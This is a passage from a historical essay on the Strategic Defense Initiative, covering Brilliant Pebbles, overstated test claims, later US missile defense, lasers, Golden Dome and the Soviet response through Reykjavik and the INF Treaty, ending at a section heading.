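One Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy a carrier satellite and all its interceptors, so Lowell Wood of Livermore proposed doing without the carriers. Thousands of small interceptors, which he called Brilliant Pebbles, would orbit separately, each in a protective shell with its own sensors and computer. Once a commander had authorized them to fire, they could find and hit missiles without further instructions. They would need no explosives, because a pound of material striking a missile at the speeds involved releases about as much energy as six pounds of TNT.

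Wood was as confident about Brilliant Pebbles as he had been about the X-ray laser. He titled a February 1987 briefing for Abrahamson "Operational Strategic Defense in the '80s". A year later, he told a conference that about 7,000 pebbles would be a reasonable number, and that the worst imaginable attack might require 100,000. He expected mass-produced pebbles to cost $100,000 each, so even 100,000 of them would cost only $10 billion. He thought an effective pebble could weigh as little as 1.5 kilograms.

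This time, outside reviewers were fairly encouraging. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, studied the design in the summer of 1989 and found no obvious technical "showstopper". It liked that the interceptors did not depend on a few valuable satellites, but warned about the performance of available parts, the vulnerability of commercial electronics to nuclear explosions, and "serious countermeasures threats". The Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense, also found no fundamental flaw.

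These reviews support the claim that engineers could have built a pebble, but not Wood's price of $100,000. By 1989, estimates ranged from $250,000 to $1 million per pebble. Henry Cooper, who led a review for the Bush administration and then ran SDIO, later put the cost of 1,000 pebbles at $11 billion in 1991 dollars, or $11 million for each place in the constellation. This included launching the pebbles, operating them for 20 years and replacing each one once. Wood's price covered only the interceptor, but the government would have had to pay for the rest too. The pebble in a 1992 test weighed 30 kilograms.

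SDIO adopted Brilliant Pebbles as its new central weapon in 1990. At first it kept the 1993 date for the president's decision, even though it would not be able to test the whole system by then. In July 1990 GAO called for a stable design and adequate testing before the decision, which the administration later postponed.

### Seven flight tests and how officials described them

No flight test of Brilliant Pebbles included an attempt to hit a target. In the first, in August 1990, a bolt on the rocket's protective cover fired too early and tore out the radio equipment 81 seconds after launch. In the third, in October 1992, the booster began to break up and safety officers destroyed it. The interceptor caused neither failure, so these two tests provide almost no evidence about whether it would have worked.

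SDIO called the second test, in April 1991, 90 percent successful. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), which reviewed seven interceptor tests between January 1990 and March 1992, found that claim overstated because SDIO had reduced the test's objectives beforehand. SDIO also said the first phase of testing was complete, but it had never tested the software for tracking a target to interception or run the harder daytime tests.

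SDIO claimed five successes and two failures in the seven tests, and GAO found inaccurate statements about four of them. The most important inaccuracy concerned a ground-based interceptor that met its test goals. The Army said the interceptor had also told the target apart from other objects, one of the hardest problems in missile defense, but GAO found that it had not.

GAO found the official explanations of the failures accurate. Officials exaggerated the success of tests that had gone fairly well, which is harder for an outsider to notice because some of the success is real.

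SDIO's evidence that a full constellation would work came from computer simulations of 40 attacks. In March 1992 GAO reported that the simulations relied on many unproven assumptions, such as how quickly the pebbles would receive permission to fire. Cooper replied that engineers always depend on simulations at such an early stage and replace the assumptions with data later. He was right about normal practice, but SDIO had been preparing for a deployment decision in 1993.

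### From GPALS to the end of Star Wars

In January 1991 President Bush gave SDI a smaller goal. The new system, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS), would protect the United States, its forces abroad and its allies from accidental launches and limited attacks. It would have to stop far fewer warheads, but GAO pointed out that it would have to stop a larger share of them, because people expect near-perfect protection from a small attack.

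The Gulf War began two weeks after Bush heard the full plan. On television, Americans watched Patriot missiles launch against Iraqi Scuds, though analysts later disputed how many the Patriots had stopped. Congress applauded when Bush announced the new goal in his State of the Union address, and late that year it passed the Missile Defense Act. This was the first time since SDI began that Congress and a president had agreed to prepare a deployment.

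The act was a compromise. It required the Pentagon to plan for one site that complied with the ABM Treaty, and it excluded Brilliant Pebbles from the first deployment but called for "robust funding" of research on them. Cooper acted on the call for funding, and at a hearing in April 1992 Senator Sam Nunn accused him of spending so much on the pebbles that the ground site could not be ready in 1996. Cooper answered that the 1996 date had never really been possible.

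Congress then cut funding for space-based interceptors from $465 million to $300 million and told SDIO to follow the treaty as it stood. SDIO moved Brilliant Pebbles to the Air Force in December 1992. On May 13, 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and announced "the end of the Star Wars era". His first priority was defending troops and allies against shorter-range missiles. The remaining work on Brilliant Pebbles stopped in December 1993.

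By then, the government had spent $30.4 billion since fiscal year 1985, a figure apparently not adjusted for inflation. About $7.9 billion went to sensors, $7.4 billion to kinetic interceptors, $5.2 billion to beam weapons and $5.0 billion to battle management and systems analysis. Most of the rest went to work on survivability and other technologies, and to the Department of Energy, which paid for the X-ray laser. Brilliant Pebbles cost about $1.2 billion.

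### Was it money or physics?

Cooper thought a lack of money had stopped the program. In January 1993 he wrote that funding, "not the state of technology", set the pace for Brilliant Pebbles, and that enough money might cut the remaining schedule by up to half. In *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget* (1992), he had already warned that the cuts the Senate was considering would make even a 2002 deployment impossible. High Frontier, an advocacy group founded by retired general Daniel Graham, still argues that the government "banished and ignored" the technology for 30 years.

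There is good evidence for part of this. From 1985 to 1993, Congress gave SDIO an average of 29 percent less than the agency requested. In 1991 SDIO canceled Starlab, an experiment in tracking targets and aiming beams, after spending $600 million on it. It also scaled back the free-electron laser after building a $72.4 million test facility. When James Carlson, a senior official, ordered the last work on the pebbles to stop, he cited the budget and said he regretted the decision because of the program's progress.

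But the cuts were too small to explain why there was no shield. SDIO and its successor received $28.4 billion, about 71 percent of the roughly $40 billion they would have had with full funding. If money had been the only limit, a nine-year research program funded at that level would have needed a little under 13 years. The estimate is crude because canceled contracts waste money and lengthen the delay, but it suggests a delay of several years, not decades.

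The administration also caused some of the damage. Congress cut the budget request every year, but SDIO kept planning as though the next one would pass in full. GAO called this "persistent optimism" and said it had led to lost effort and higher risks. If SDIO had expected the cuts, it could have started fewer projects and finished more of them.

Technical problems best explain the earliest retreat. SDIO took beam weapons out of the first deployment in 1986 and 1987, before the deepest budget cuts and more than four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. It redesigned the space-based interceptor because the carriers were expensive and easy to attack. These decisions replaced the promise of a shield with a plan for a partial defense while the Soviet threat remained.

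The ABM Treaty mattered more for Brilliant Pebbles, which were to be based in space. But the United States left the treaty in 2002, under a president who strongly supported missile defense, and deployed no interceptors in space over the next two decades. So the treaty can't be the whole explanation either.

The end of the Cold War removed the main reason to pay for the system. Aspin said the country no longer needed a crash program against "a threat that has receded". If the Soviet Union had survived, a president might well have pushed for Brilliant Pebbles, and nobody knows how the interceptors would have performed.

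SDI's defenders have a good case for Brilliant Pebbles as a limited defense but a weak one for the population shield. The beam weapons clearly arrived much later than their supporters hoped. Brilliant Pebbles is a poor example of a failed technical forecast, because the government canceled the program before anyone had tried to hit a missile with one of the interceptors. Counting every canceled program as a technical failure would make forecasters look less accurate than they were.

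### The interceptors that survived

The Army showed that one missile could hit another in June 1984, when its interceptor destroyed a mock warhead in space. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that an earlier plan to rig the tests had not affected this result. CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense* traces the current US long-range interceptor to that experiment and several later SDI projects, including Brilliant Pebbles.

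The first of these interceptors went into a silo in Alaska in 2004, and 44 were in place in Alaska and California by the end of 2017. They are meant to stop a small attack, such as one from North Korea. In intercept tests between 1999 and the end of 2023, they hit the target 12 times out of 21, or 57 percent of the time. At that rate, firing four at one warhead would give a 97 percent chance of at least one hit if the failures were independent, but a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the other three.

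Officials sometimes made the test results look better by counting only tests in which the interceptor reached the last seconds before impact. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Assessment of the MDA's 'Endgame Success' Argument* objected that earlier failures should count too. With those failures included, the early success rate for midcourse systems was 41 percent. In the group's view, the tests were also so artificial that even a perfect record would have revealed little about performance in a real attack. The same objection applies to the later, better record.

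Defenses against shorter-range missiles have done best. In 1993 officials expected an improved Patriot in 1998 and a longer-range system called THAAD in 2001. The Army received them in 2001 and 2008, three and seven years late, and both have since destroyed missiles in combat. They protect much smaller areas than SDI was supposed to, usually against slower missiles with fewer decoys.

### Lasers after SDI

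The best test of SDI's hopes for lasers was the Airborne Laser, a Boeing 747 with a powerful chemical laser in its nose. On February 11, 2010, it destroyed a short-range ballistic missile off California while the missile's engine was still burning, which nobody had done before. The physicists' 1987 timetable for beam weapons was, if anything, too optimistic.

The plane was nevertheless useless as a weapon. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had told Congress in 2009 that the laser would need to be 20 to 30 times as powerful to fire from a reasonable distance. Otherwise the plane would have to circle close to the launch site, inside or near enemy territory, for as long as the threat lasted. The Pentagon ended the program in 2011, after about 15 years and $5 billion.

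Smaller lasers have entered service against drones and other short-range threats. The U.S. Navy has one on the destroyer *Preble*, and Israel's military received its first 100-kilowatt Iron Beam in December 2025.

In May 2025 Israel's defense ministry and the manufacturer Rafael announced that soldiers had used less powerful laser prototypes to shoot down dozens of drones in the war that began in October 2023, and they released video. Both want the weapon to look good, so the exact number deserves some caution. Lin wrote in 2026 that nobody had documented a laser kill on the battlefield. An official announcement with footage is documentation, so this is too strong unless he meant independent confirmation.

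These weapons still fall very far short of Reagan's shield. A 100-kilowatt laser has a two-hundredth of the power that the 1987 study required of a chemical laser. Distance makes the gap much larger, because with the same laser and mirror, a beam's spot is 100 times as wide at 1,000 kilometers as at 10 kilometers, and the beam is only a ten-thousandth as intense. Drones are also easier targets than missiles because they are slower and more fragile.

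### Which promises were early

Several ideas from the 1980s now look premature rather than wrong. Kinetic interceptors work against some targets, and a laser has destroyed a rising missile. Wood believed companies could mass-produce small, capable satellites from largely commercial parts. That seemed extravagant in 1988, but SpaceX now operates thousands of communications satellites. The Fletcher team expected that parts of a defense might be ready between 1990 and 2000, which was only a few years off if the interceptors in Alaska count.

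SDI's central promises remain unmet. No country can protect its population from a large nuclear attack, and nobody has put a working missile-defense interceptor or laser into orbit. The Fletcher team estimated that it would take ten to twenty years to solve the problem of telling warheads from good decoys in space. More than 40 years later, it is still unsolved. No nationwide defense has passed Nitze's cost test.

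### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a new national missile defense, which he soon named Golden Dome. It would stop ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit. In May he put the price at $175 billion. According to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), he expected it to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029. Reagan had allowed until the end of the century or longer for his own missile defense.

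The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system with roughly the abilities described in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The system would have four layers, with several thousand satellites, about six sites to defend against long-range missiles and 35 regional sites to defend against hypersonic and cruise missiles (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Space-based interceptors account for more than half the total, according to DefenseScoop (2026), which reported that the administration's own estimate was $185 billion by then.

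The sixfold difference does not prove that the White House made a sixfold error, because the Budget Office had to invent a design and included two decades of operation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the administration had released so few details that the Office called it "impossible" to estimate the long-term cost of the system the administration actually had in mind. More worryingly, even this $1.2 trillion system would not be the population shield, since Russia or China could overwhelm it and some missiles would get through.

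Launch has become much cheaper, and supporters of Golden Dome argue that this has removed the main obstacle to Brilliant Pebbles. In May 2025 the Budget Office recalculated the cost of a small constellation, enough to stop one or two North Korean missiles. Lower launch prices reduced the cost of the cheapest version by 39 percent, from $264 billion to $161 billion over 20 years, and of the most expensive by 35 percent, from $831 billion to $542 billion, in 2025 dollars. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reported that most of the remaining cost is for the interceptors themselves. A defense against Russia or China would need many more of them.

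Cheaper launch does not change how many interceptors are out of range at any moment. By the figures in the American Physical Society's 2025 study, each additional solid-fuel missile that North Korea launches at the same time requires about 1,600 more interceptors in orbit. At Cooper's $11 million each, those interceptors would cost $17.6 billion in 1991 dollars, far more than any missile costs. At the $100,000 each that Wood hoped for, they would cost $160 million, and the defender might be able to compete. Golden Dome's prospects against a large attack therefore depend on making the interceptors themselves extremely cheap, because even free launch would not reduce the total cost enough.

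The Society was also pessimistic about the rest of the defense. It considered only a small North Korean attack with fairly simple missiles, and still expected many of the hardest problems to remain unsolved for 15 years or more. Decoys were again among the main difficulties. The study gives little reason to expect a complete defense by 2029, though it does not rule out every useful one.

Golden Dome has begun to follow SDI's path in its budget and its goals. In August 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, said the program had committed 90 percent of its available money (Aerospace America, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, 2026). He also warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made the funding a priority (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026).

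Golden Dome's first phase has a narrower purpose than Trump originally promised. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* says it is meant to deter both an attack aimed at killing the country's leaders and a limited strike by a rogue state. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) described the same two aims in October. SDI took eight years to go from Reagan's shield to the similarly limited goals of GPALS, while Golden Dome took less than two to reach these goals for its first phase.

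## 1983 to 1991: what the Soviet Union did in response

Soviet leaders had to respond to SDI long before anyone could know whether it would work. They protested at once, but for two years they started no dedicated program to match or defeat it. In July 1985 they approved a large package of missile-defense and space-weapon projects, and in 1987 they turned to cheaper ways of getting past an American missile defense.

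### The Kataev papers

Most of the details stayed secret until researchers read the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an engineer who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990. His copies of official documents and notes from the time fill 20 boxes at the Hoover Institution, according to Porfirenko's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (2007). Pavel Podvig combined these papers with interviews and memoirs in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to work out what the Soviet government ordered and when.

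The papers are good evidence for orders and schedules but weaker evidence for motives. Kataev worked on the defense-industry side of the party, so he could see what the ministries proposed but not everything that persuaded the leaders. The archives of the General Staff, which planned for war, are still closed, as Savranskaya and Blanton point out in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. When Podvig finds no sign that officials discussed something, the evidence may be in unreleased documents. He also warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he judges the size of a program mainly by what engineers built and tested.

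### Alarm without a program

After Reagan's speech, the Soviet leadership accused the United States of trying to make Soviet retaliation ineffective so that it could strike first. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defenses. They thought Moscow would value them mainly against an American force already weakened by a Soviet first strike.

In August 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing its anti-satellite weapons. Podvig traces both steps to earlier diplomacy and to a campaign by scientists that began before Reagan's speech. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could not link the subject of any of them to SDI. This is not very surprising, because SDI did not formally exist until January 1984.

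The commission asked for a technical assessment from a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives led by Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist. The group concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The American Physical Society reached a similar view in 1987. Soviet scientists could also learn from Terra-3, a large laser program that the government had ended in 1978 after it failed to reach the performance needed to stop warheads. But Velikhov's group also recommended more research on beam weapons, which may have helped the defense industry argue for money.

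Soviet negotiators walked out of arms-control talks in November 1983, when the United States began to deploy new intermediate-range missiles in Europe. A year later, the two governments agreed to resume talks. In October 1986 talking points, which the State Department has published, the White House claimed that SDI "brought the Soviets back to the negotiating table".

Podvig disagrees. Moscow did insist on discussing space weapons, but it had long held that neither side could safely reduce its missiles while the other was free to build defenses. He argues that Moscow would have offered concessions on offensive weapons if stopping SDI had been its main goal, but its positions in late 1984 were almost the same as in 1983. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a government can return to talks out of worry and still save its concessions for later. The White House had even less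 evidence, since it inferred the cause from the order of events.

### Fear of an attack from space

Soviet leaders objected strongly to SDI, which is hard to explain if their scientists doubted that it would work. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) gives an explanation that most histories had missed. Some Soviet officials worried less about a shield than about "space-strike weapons", orbital weapons that could hit targets on the ground.

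A laser that can burn through a rising missile might also set fire to a city. Westwick gives the example of a 25-megawatt laser in orbit that delivers a kilojoule per square centimeter to a missile. If about as much energy reached the ground, it could easily ignite buildings or kill people, with almost no warning. In June 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become the Soviet leader that March, wrote to Reagan that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon. He added that neither side could rely on the other's good intentions, and that each had to judge a weapon by what it could do.

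Some American analysts took the possibility seriously too. In May 1985 Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli of R&D Associates, a think tank close to the Pentagon, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defense could burn a city in minutes. Physicists from the National Academy of Sciences briefed the State Department on the question in March 1986. They agreed that such attacks were possible but thought lasers were an inefficient way to start fires and useless against missile silos. They saw little reason for the United States to use lasers this way when it already had nuclear weapons.

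The physicists had the better technical argument. The beams from two of SDI's best-known weapons, the X-ray laser and the hydrogen fluoride laser, could not have reached the ground through the atmosphere, and nobody had built a powerful enough laser at any wavelength. But Gorbachev's point about intentions was sound, and American officials relied on the same principle when they assessed Soviet weapons. The fear of space-strike weapons was therefore exaggerated but probably sincere, at least among some officers and scientists. It also gave the people who built Soviet space weapons a reason to ask for more money.

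### The package of July 1985

On July 15, 1985, the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two groups of projects, called D-20 and SK-1000. The projects were meant to have the technology for a multilayered missile defense ready by 1995, in case the country needed one. The government did not commit to deploying one, so on paper the Soviet program was research, much like SDI.

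D-20 covered ground-based defenses and belonged to the Ministry of Radio Industry. It centered on A-135, a new interceptor system to defend Moscow, and its two planned successors. It also included systems to protect missile silos. One of these, Sambo, would apparently have used metal rods to destroy warheads just above the silo.

SK-1000 belonged to the Ministry of General Machine Building, which built missiles and spacecraft. The program included studies of beam weapons against missiles, but its most advanced weapons were for attacking satellites. Skif was an orbiting laser, Kaskad an orbiting interceptor, Kamin a space mine, and Naryad-V an interceptor that a silo-launched missile would carry.

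Much of SK-1000 was older than SDI, though the program can look like a Soviet Star Wars. The government had started Skif and Kaskad in 1976 and approved A-135 in 1978. SK-1000 also included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite program of the time, among them the Mir space station, the Buran space shuttle and navigation satellites, most of which had little to do with missile defense. Podvig thinks the ministry bundled them together to get more reliable funding. Counting the whole package as a response to SDI would greatly overstate SDI's effect.

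SDI probably helped the ministries win approval. In a Potomac Institute article, Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, reports that M.I. Gerasev of the Soviet Institute for the USA and Canada recalled "zealots" who welcomed Reagan's program and expected generous funding from the government. Westwick writes that Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet Union's main space-science institute, were skeptical of SDI, while the Ministry of General Machine Building wanted a large program to match it and the ministry's analysis institute promoted the most alarming ideas about American plans.

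Gorbachev's briefings before his 1986 summit with Reagan were alarming too. His advisers told him that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defenses and that the United States expected to begin full-scale development of X-ray lasers in the second half of the 1990s. They said Americans expected at most 0.1 percent of missiles to get through, the Fletcher team's figure for a three-layer defense. Yonas suggests that CIA disinformation may have been behind such briefings, but he has no direct evidence. A simpler explanation is that Soviet officials repeated the optimistic claims Americans had published. Sagdeev later wrote that if Americans oversold SDI, "we Russians overbought it". Repeating those claims would also have suited ministries that wanted money.

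The clearest example of a ministry's influence is the spacecraft Skif-DM. In 1984 engineers were planning a demonstration version of Skif with a real laser, though one too weak to destroy satellites. After the July 1985 decision, the ministry wanted something to launch as early as 1986 on the first flight of its giant new Energia rocket, because Buran would not be ready. The engineers first planned to launch a dummy. Day and Kennedy's *Barbarian in space* reports that a week later the minister, Oleg Baklanov, told them they needed something "meaty" that would work in orbit for a week, and that the requirement soon became a month. The engineers did not believe they could meet the deadline.

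The spacecraft was 37 meters long and weighed about 80 tons. It carried a radar, a low-power laser for aiming, and targets to release and track, but not the main laser. It also had equipment to vent gas without pushing itself off course, which it would need to do if it carried a large gas laser. In October 1986 the Soviet Union was closer than the United States to launching a very large test spacecraft, but it still had no working laser weapon to put on it. Smithsonian Magazine goes further and says the Soviet Union was closer to fielding a weapon in space.

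### Reykjavik, October 1986

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on October 11 and 12, 1986. Gorbachev opened with a package of proposals, which the State Department summarizes:

- Both countries would cut their strategic offensive weapons by half.
- They would eliminate their longer-range intermediate-range missiles in Europe, limit Soviet ones in Asia and begin talks on shorter-range missiles.
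- They would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, and during that time would keep work on space-based defenses inside laboratories.

The offer on intermediate-range missiles was close to what the United States had wanted since 1981. But Gorbachev insisted that Reagan accept the whole package, so Reagan could not get the other terms without accepting the laboratory limit.

Reagan made his last offer on the second evening. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* gives the Soviet version of the exchange. Reagan agreed to stay in the treaty for ten years and to halve strategic weapons in the first five. The two countries would eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, after which either could deploy a defense. Gorbachev asked why the second stage covered only missiles when the first also covered bombers. Reagan then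 asked whether they might eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev was willing.

Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on testing. Reagan's text allowed whatever research, development and testing the ABM Treaty permitted, while Gorbachev wanted it to confine testing to the laboratory. The treaty already banned testing space-based defenses, but Reagan said the two governments interpreted it differently. Gorbachev feared that without the word "laboratory" the United States would test in space and claim to be obeying the treaty. Reagan thought accepting the word would break his promise to the American people. Gorbachev answered that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he destroyed Soviet missiles while the United States prepared a defense for the end of the ten years. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favor, but Gorbachev refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

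Reagan and Gorbachev gave different accounts of what Gorbachev wanted. Reagan wrote in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, that the Soviet package was aimed at killing SDI. Gorbachev said during the talks that he was not trying to bury SDI, according to the American record at the National Security Archive. His proposal would have let laboratory research continue but kept the United States from learning whether a defense worked in space.

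The laboratory limit would have slowed SDI's beam weapons little, since the American Physical Society estimated that they needed a decade or more of research anyway. Yonas also thinks there was enough laboratory work to keep scientists busy for ten years. The limit would have been a much greater obstacle to the kinetic interceptors that Reagan approved two months later for the first deployment. Gorbachev was trying to prevent tests of beam weapons before 1996, but Velikhov's group did not expect such weapons before 2000.

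Yonas believes that Gorbachev was partly trying to restrain his own weapons builders, above all Baklanov, who was preparing to launch Skif-DM. Podvig's finding that Soviet leaders doubted they could control their defense industry gives this some support. But Gorbachev's refusal can be explained without a hidden motive. He was offering to give up the weapons that could overwhelm a defense, and a weak defense becomes much more dangerous when the other side has few missiles left.

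More than a single word stood in the way of a nuclear disarmament agreement. According to the National Security Archive (2019), former American officials visiting Moscow in February 1987 told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, that Congress would never have ratified one.

Two days after the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that the Americans were wrong to think they could exhaust the Soviet Union with an arms race or gain superiority through SDI. The members agreed to keep the package together. Gorbachev told them not to touch the defense budget and to pay special attention to a possible response to SDI. The notes of the meeting are in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*.

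### The failure of Skif-DM

Testing a space weapon now looked awkward for a government trying to ban such tests. In February 1987 officials canceled the most weapon-like experiments on Skif-DM, including releasing and tracking targets. Gorbachev visited the launch site at Baikonur in May, and the Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment.

Energia lifted off on May 15, 1987 and worked well. Skif-DM, mounted on the rocket's side, then had to turn halfway around before firing its own engines to reach orbit. It turned but kept rotating, according to Astronautics Now, and fell into the Pacific. Podvig blames an error in the guidance software. Success might have been worse for Gorbachev than failure, because the Soviet Union would then have had a prototype battle station in orbit while asking the United States to keep its weapons in the laboratory.

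By September all work on the next Skif spacecraft had stopped, though nobody formally canceled it. Podvig found no sign that research on the other beam weapons in SK-1000 continued after 1987. Work on the Moscow defense continued but slowed. The military had set missile defense requirements that engineers could not meet, and SDI had the same problem.

### Cheaper ways to defeat a shield

On October 14, 1986, the same day Gorbachev reported on Reykjavik, the Politburo ordered faster work on countermeasures against an American defense, especially its space-based parts. The Defense Council received the plans the following July, and the government approved them soon afterward. One part, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), was meant to help Soviet missiles survive and get through the defense. The other, Kontseptsiya-R, was meant to attack the satellites that a space-based defense depended on.

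Protivodeystviye included most of the countermeasures that American critics of SDI had proposed. Rockets would burn faster, spin, and carry heat-absorbing coatings. Warheads would maneuver or glide, accompanied by better decoys. Some of these projects dated from 1984 or earlier, but they were now part of a common plan.

One of the more original ideas was a modular missile. The SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, normally had a single second stage. Engineers studied a version with eight small second stages, which would separate and fly on under their own power once the first stage had finished. If the Soviet Union launched 100 such missiles, the defense would face 800 burning targets for the rest of the boost phase, and each successful shot would destroy only about an eighth of a missile's load. This would remove most of the advantage of attacking early, before one target becomes many.

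The engineers estimated that the change would only slightly reduce the missile's carrying capacity. Their estimate deserves the same caution as SDIO's, because they had a stake in the answer and never built the missile. But their task was easier than SDIO's, since they were rearranging rocket stages, which they already knew how to make.

In Soviet estimates, Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. These figures make the countermeasures look cheaper than they were, because SK-1000 included Buran, Mir and other projects that the Soviet Union wanted anyway, and Kontseptsiya-R left out the missile improvements in Protivodeystviye. The comparison with D-20 is fairer, though still rough.

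The Soviet Union put none of the Protivodeystviye measures into service. It had planned them in case the United States left the ABM Treaty or the two countries failed to agree on arms cuts. The next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s, so engineers could wait to see whether SDI became a real defense before adding the measures. Podvig argues that the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their missiles.

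### Separating SDI from the missile treaty

In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles without first settling the dispute over SDI. This led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

A well-known account gives Andrei Sakharov much of the credit for Gorbachev's decision to stop tying missile cuts to SDI. Sakharov was a physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's most famous dissident. Gorbachev released him from internal exile in December 1986. At a disarmament forum in Moscow in February 1987, with Gorbachev present, Sakharov criticized SDI but also argued against making missile cuts depend on it. Gorbachev dropped the link about two weeks later.

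Sakharov's speech probably helped, but he was not the first to suggest a separate treaty on the missiles in Europe. American negotiators had long wanted one, and the former officials who visited Moscow that month suggested it too. At the Politburo meeting after Reykjavik, Yegor Ligachev, a senior member, said he had considered separating these missiles from the rest of the package but had decided against it. Sakharov had also been away from weapons work since 1968, as Westwick points out, so he had more moral authority than current technical knowledge.

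The document closest to the decision is a memorandum that Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's main advisers, wrote on February 25. He argued that Reagan was politically weak and would leave office in two years, so the Soviet Union needed to make a bold offer soon if it wanted any treaty with him. He also hoped the offer would soften European anger over a Soviet nuclear test planned for the next day. The National Security Archive notes with surprise that he did not base his case on SDI. On February 26 Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, made very similar arguments to the Politburo, which approved the change. Gorbachev announced it two days later.

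Less fear of SDI may still have made the decision easier. In March 1986, Gorbachev had asked his advisers whether they should stop being so afraid of it. Savranskaya and Blanton think that by early 1987 he had largely lost his fear of a first strike from space, partly because of scientists such as Velikhov and Sagdeev and partly because he trusted Reagan more. Podvig's explanation is confidence in countermeasures. The timing weakens it, because the government did not approve the final plans until that summer. But he cites a memorandum from January 27, 1987 that already described many of the countermeasures and considered what to do if the United States left the ABM Treaty. The leaders could therefore have known they had options, although nobody has shown that this memorandum influenced them.

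Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington in December 1987 (Podvig misdates the summit to September). The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States 846. When Reagan said at the summit that he intended to deploy SDI, Gorbachev told him to go ahead: "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work."

The Soviet government stopped letting SDI block one treaty well before it stopped opposing SDI. Podvig writes that it effectively dropped the issue of missile defense at this summit, but Westwick shows that this is too strong. Gorbachev complained about space-strike weapons again in May 1988, and Soviet negotiators kept linking SDI to START, the separate talks on long-range weapons. Shevardnadze gave up that link only in 1989, without the approval of the agency heads who normally settled arms-control positions. By then SDIO was turning from lasers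 to Brilliant Pebbles, which could not attack targets on the ground. Historians still disagree about how much these events contributed to the end of the Cold War.

### What survived

As money and political support shrank, the cheaper and more practical projects did best. The table gives Podvig's account of seven of them.

| Project | Purpose | When it began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
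| Skif | Attack satellites with an orbiting laser | 1976 | Work on the spacecraft stopped by September 1987 |
| A-135 | Defend Moscow with ground-based interceptors | Approved in 1978 | Entered experimental service in December 1989 |
| IS-MU | Attack satellites with an interceptor launched from the ground | By 1984 | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
| Kontakt | Attack satellites with a rocket launched from a fighter aircraft | November 1984 | Never reached flight tests |
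| Naryad-V | Attack satellites with interceptors launched from missile silos | July 1985 | One test flight in 1990; its upper stage became the Briz-K space booster |
| Albatros | Get past defenses with a gliding warhead | February 1987 | The missile was canceled in 1989, but the glider flew in 1990 and again in 2004 |
| Universal | Replace older missiles with a new single-warhead one | 1989 | Became the Topol-M, which Russia first deployed in 1997 |

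Only some of these weapons were largely a response to SDI. Kontakt copied an American anti-satellite weapon that was not part of SDI, and the Soviet government approved it two weeks after the second American test. IS-MU updated an older system. The Foreign Ministry tried several times in 1989 and 1990 to cancel IS-MU, but the defense industry saved it by arguing that the country might need to destroy SDI's satellites or want something to trade in negotiations.

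Albatros has a stronger connection to SDI. Its glider would stay in the atmosphere for most of its flight, which would make it hard for an American defense to detect and intercept. But NPO Mashinostroyeniya, the design bureau that proposed it, was the only Soviet missile bureau without an intercontinental missile in development, and Podvig says Albatros was its way to get one. Russia tested the glider again in 2004, after both SDI and the Soviet Union had ended, and officials presented it as an answer to the missile defense the United States was then deploying.

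## Since 1991: did the program put decisive pressure on Moscow?

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, some of SDI's supporters argued that its technical critics had missed the point, because the program had persuaded Soviet leaders to give up the Cold War without ever stopping a missile. If they are right, SDI is a strong example of a promise that changed a rival's behavior even though nobody could keep it.

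### The claim at its strongest

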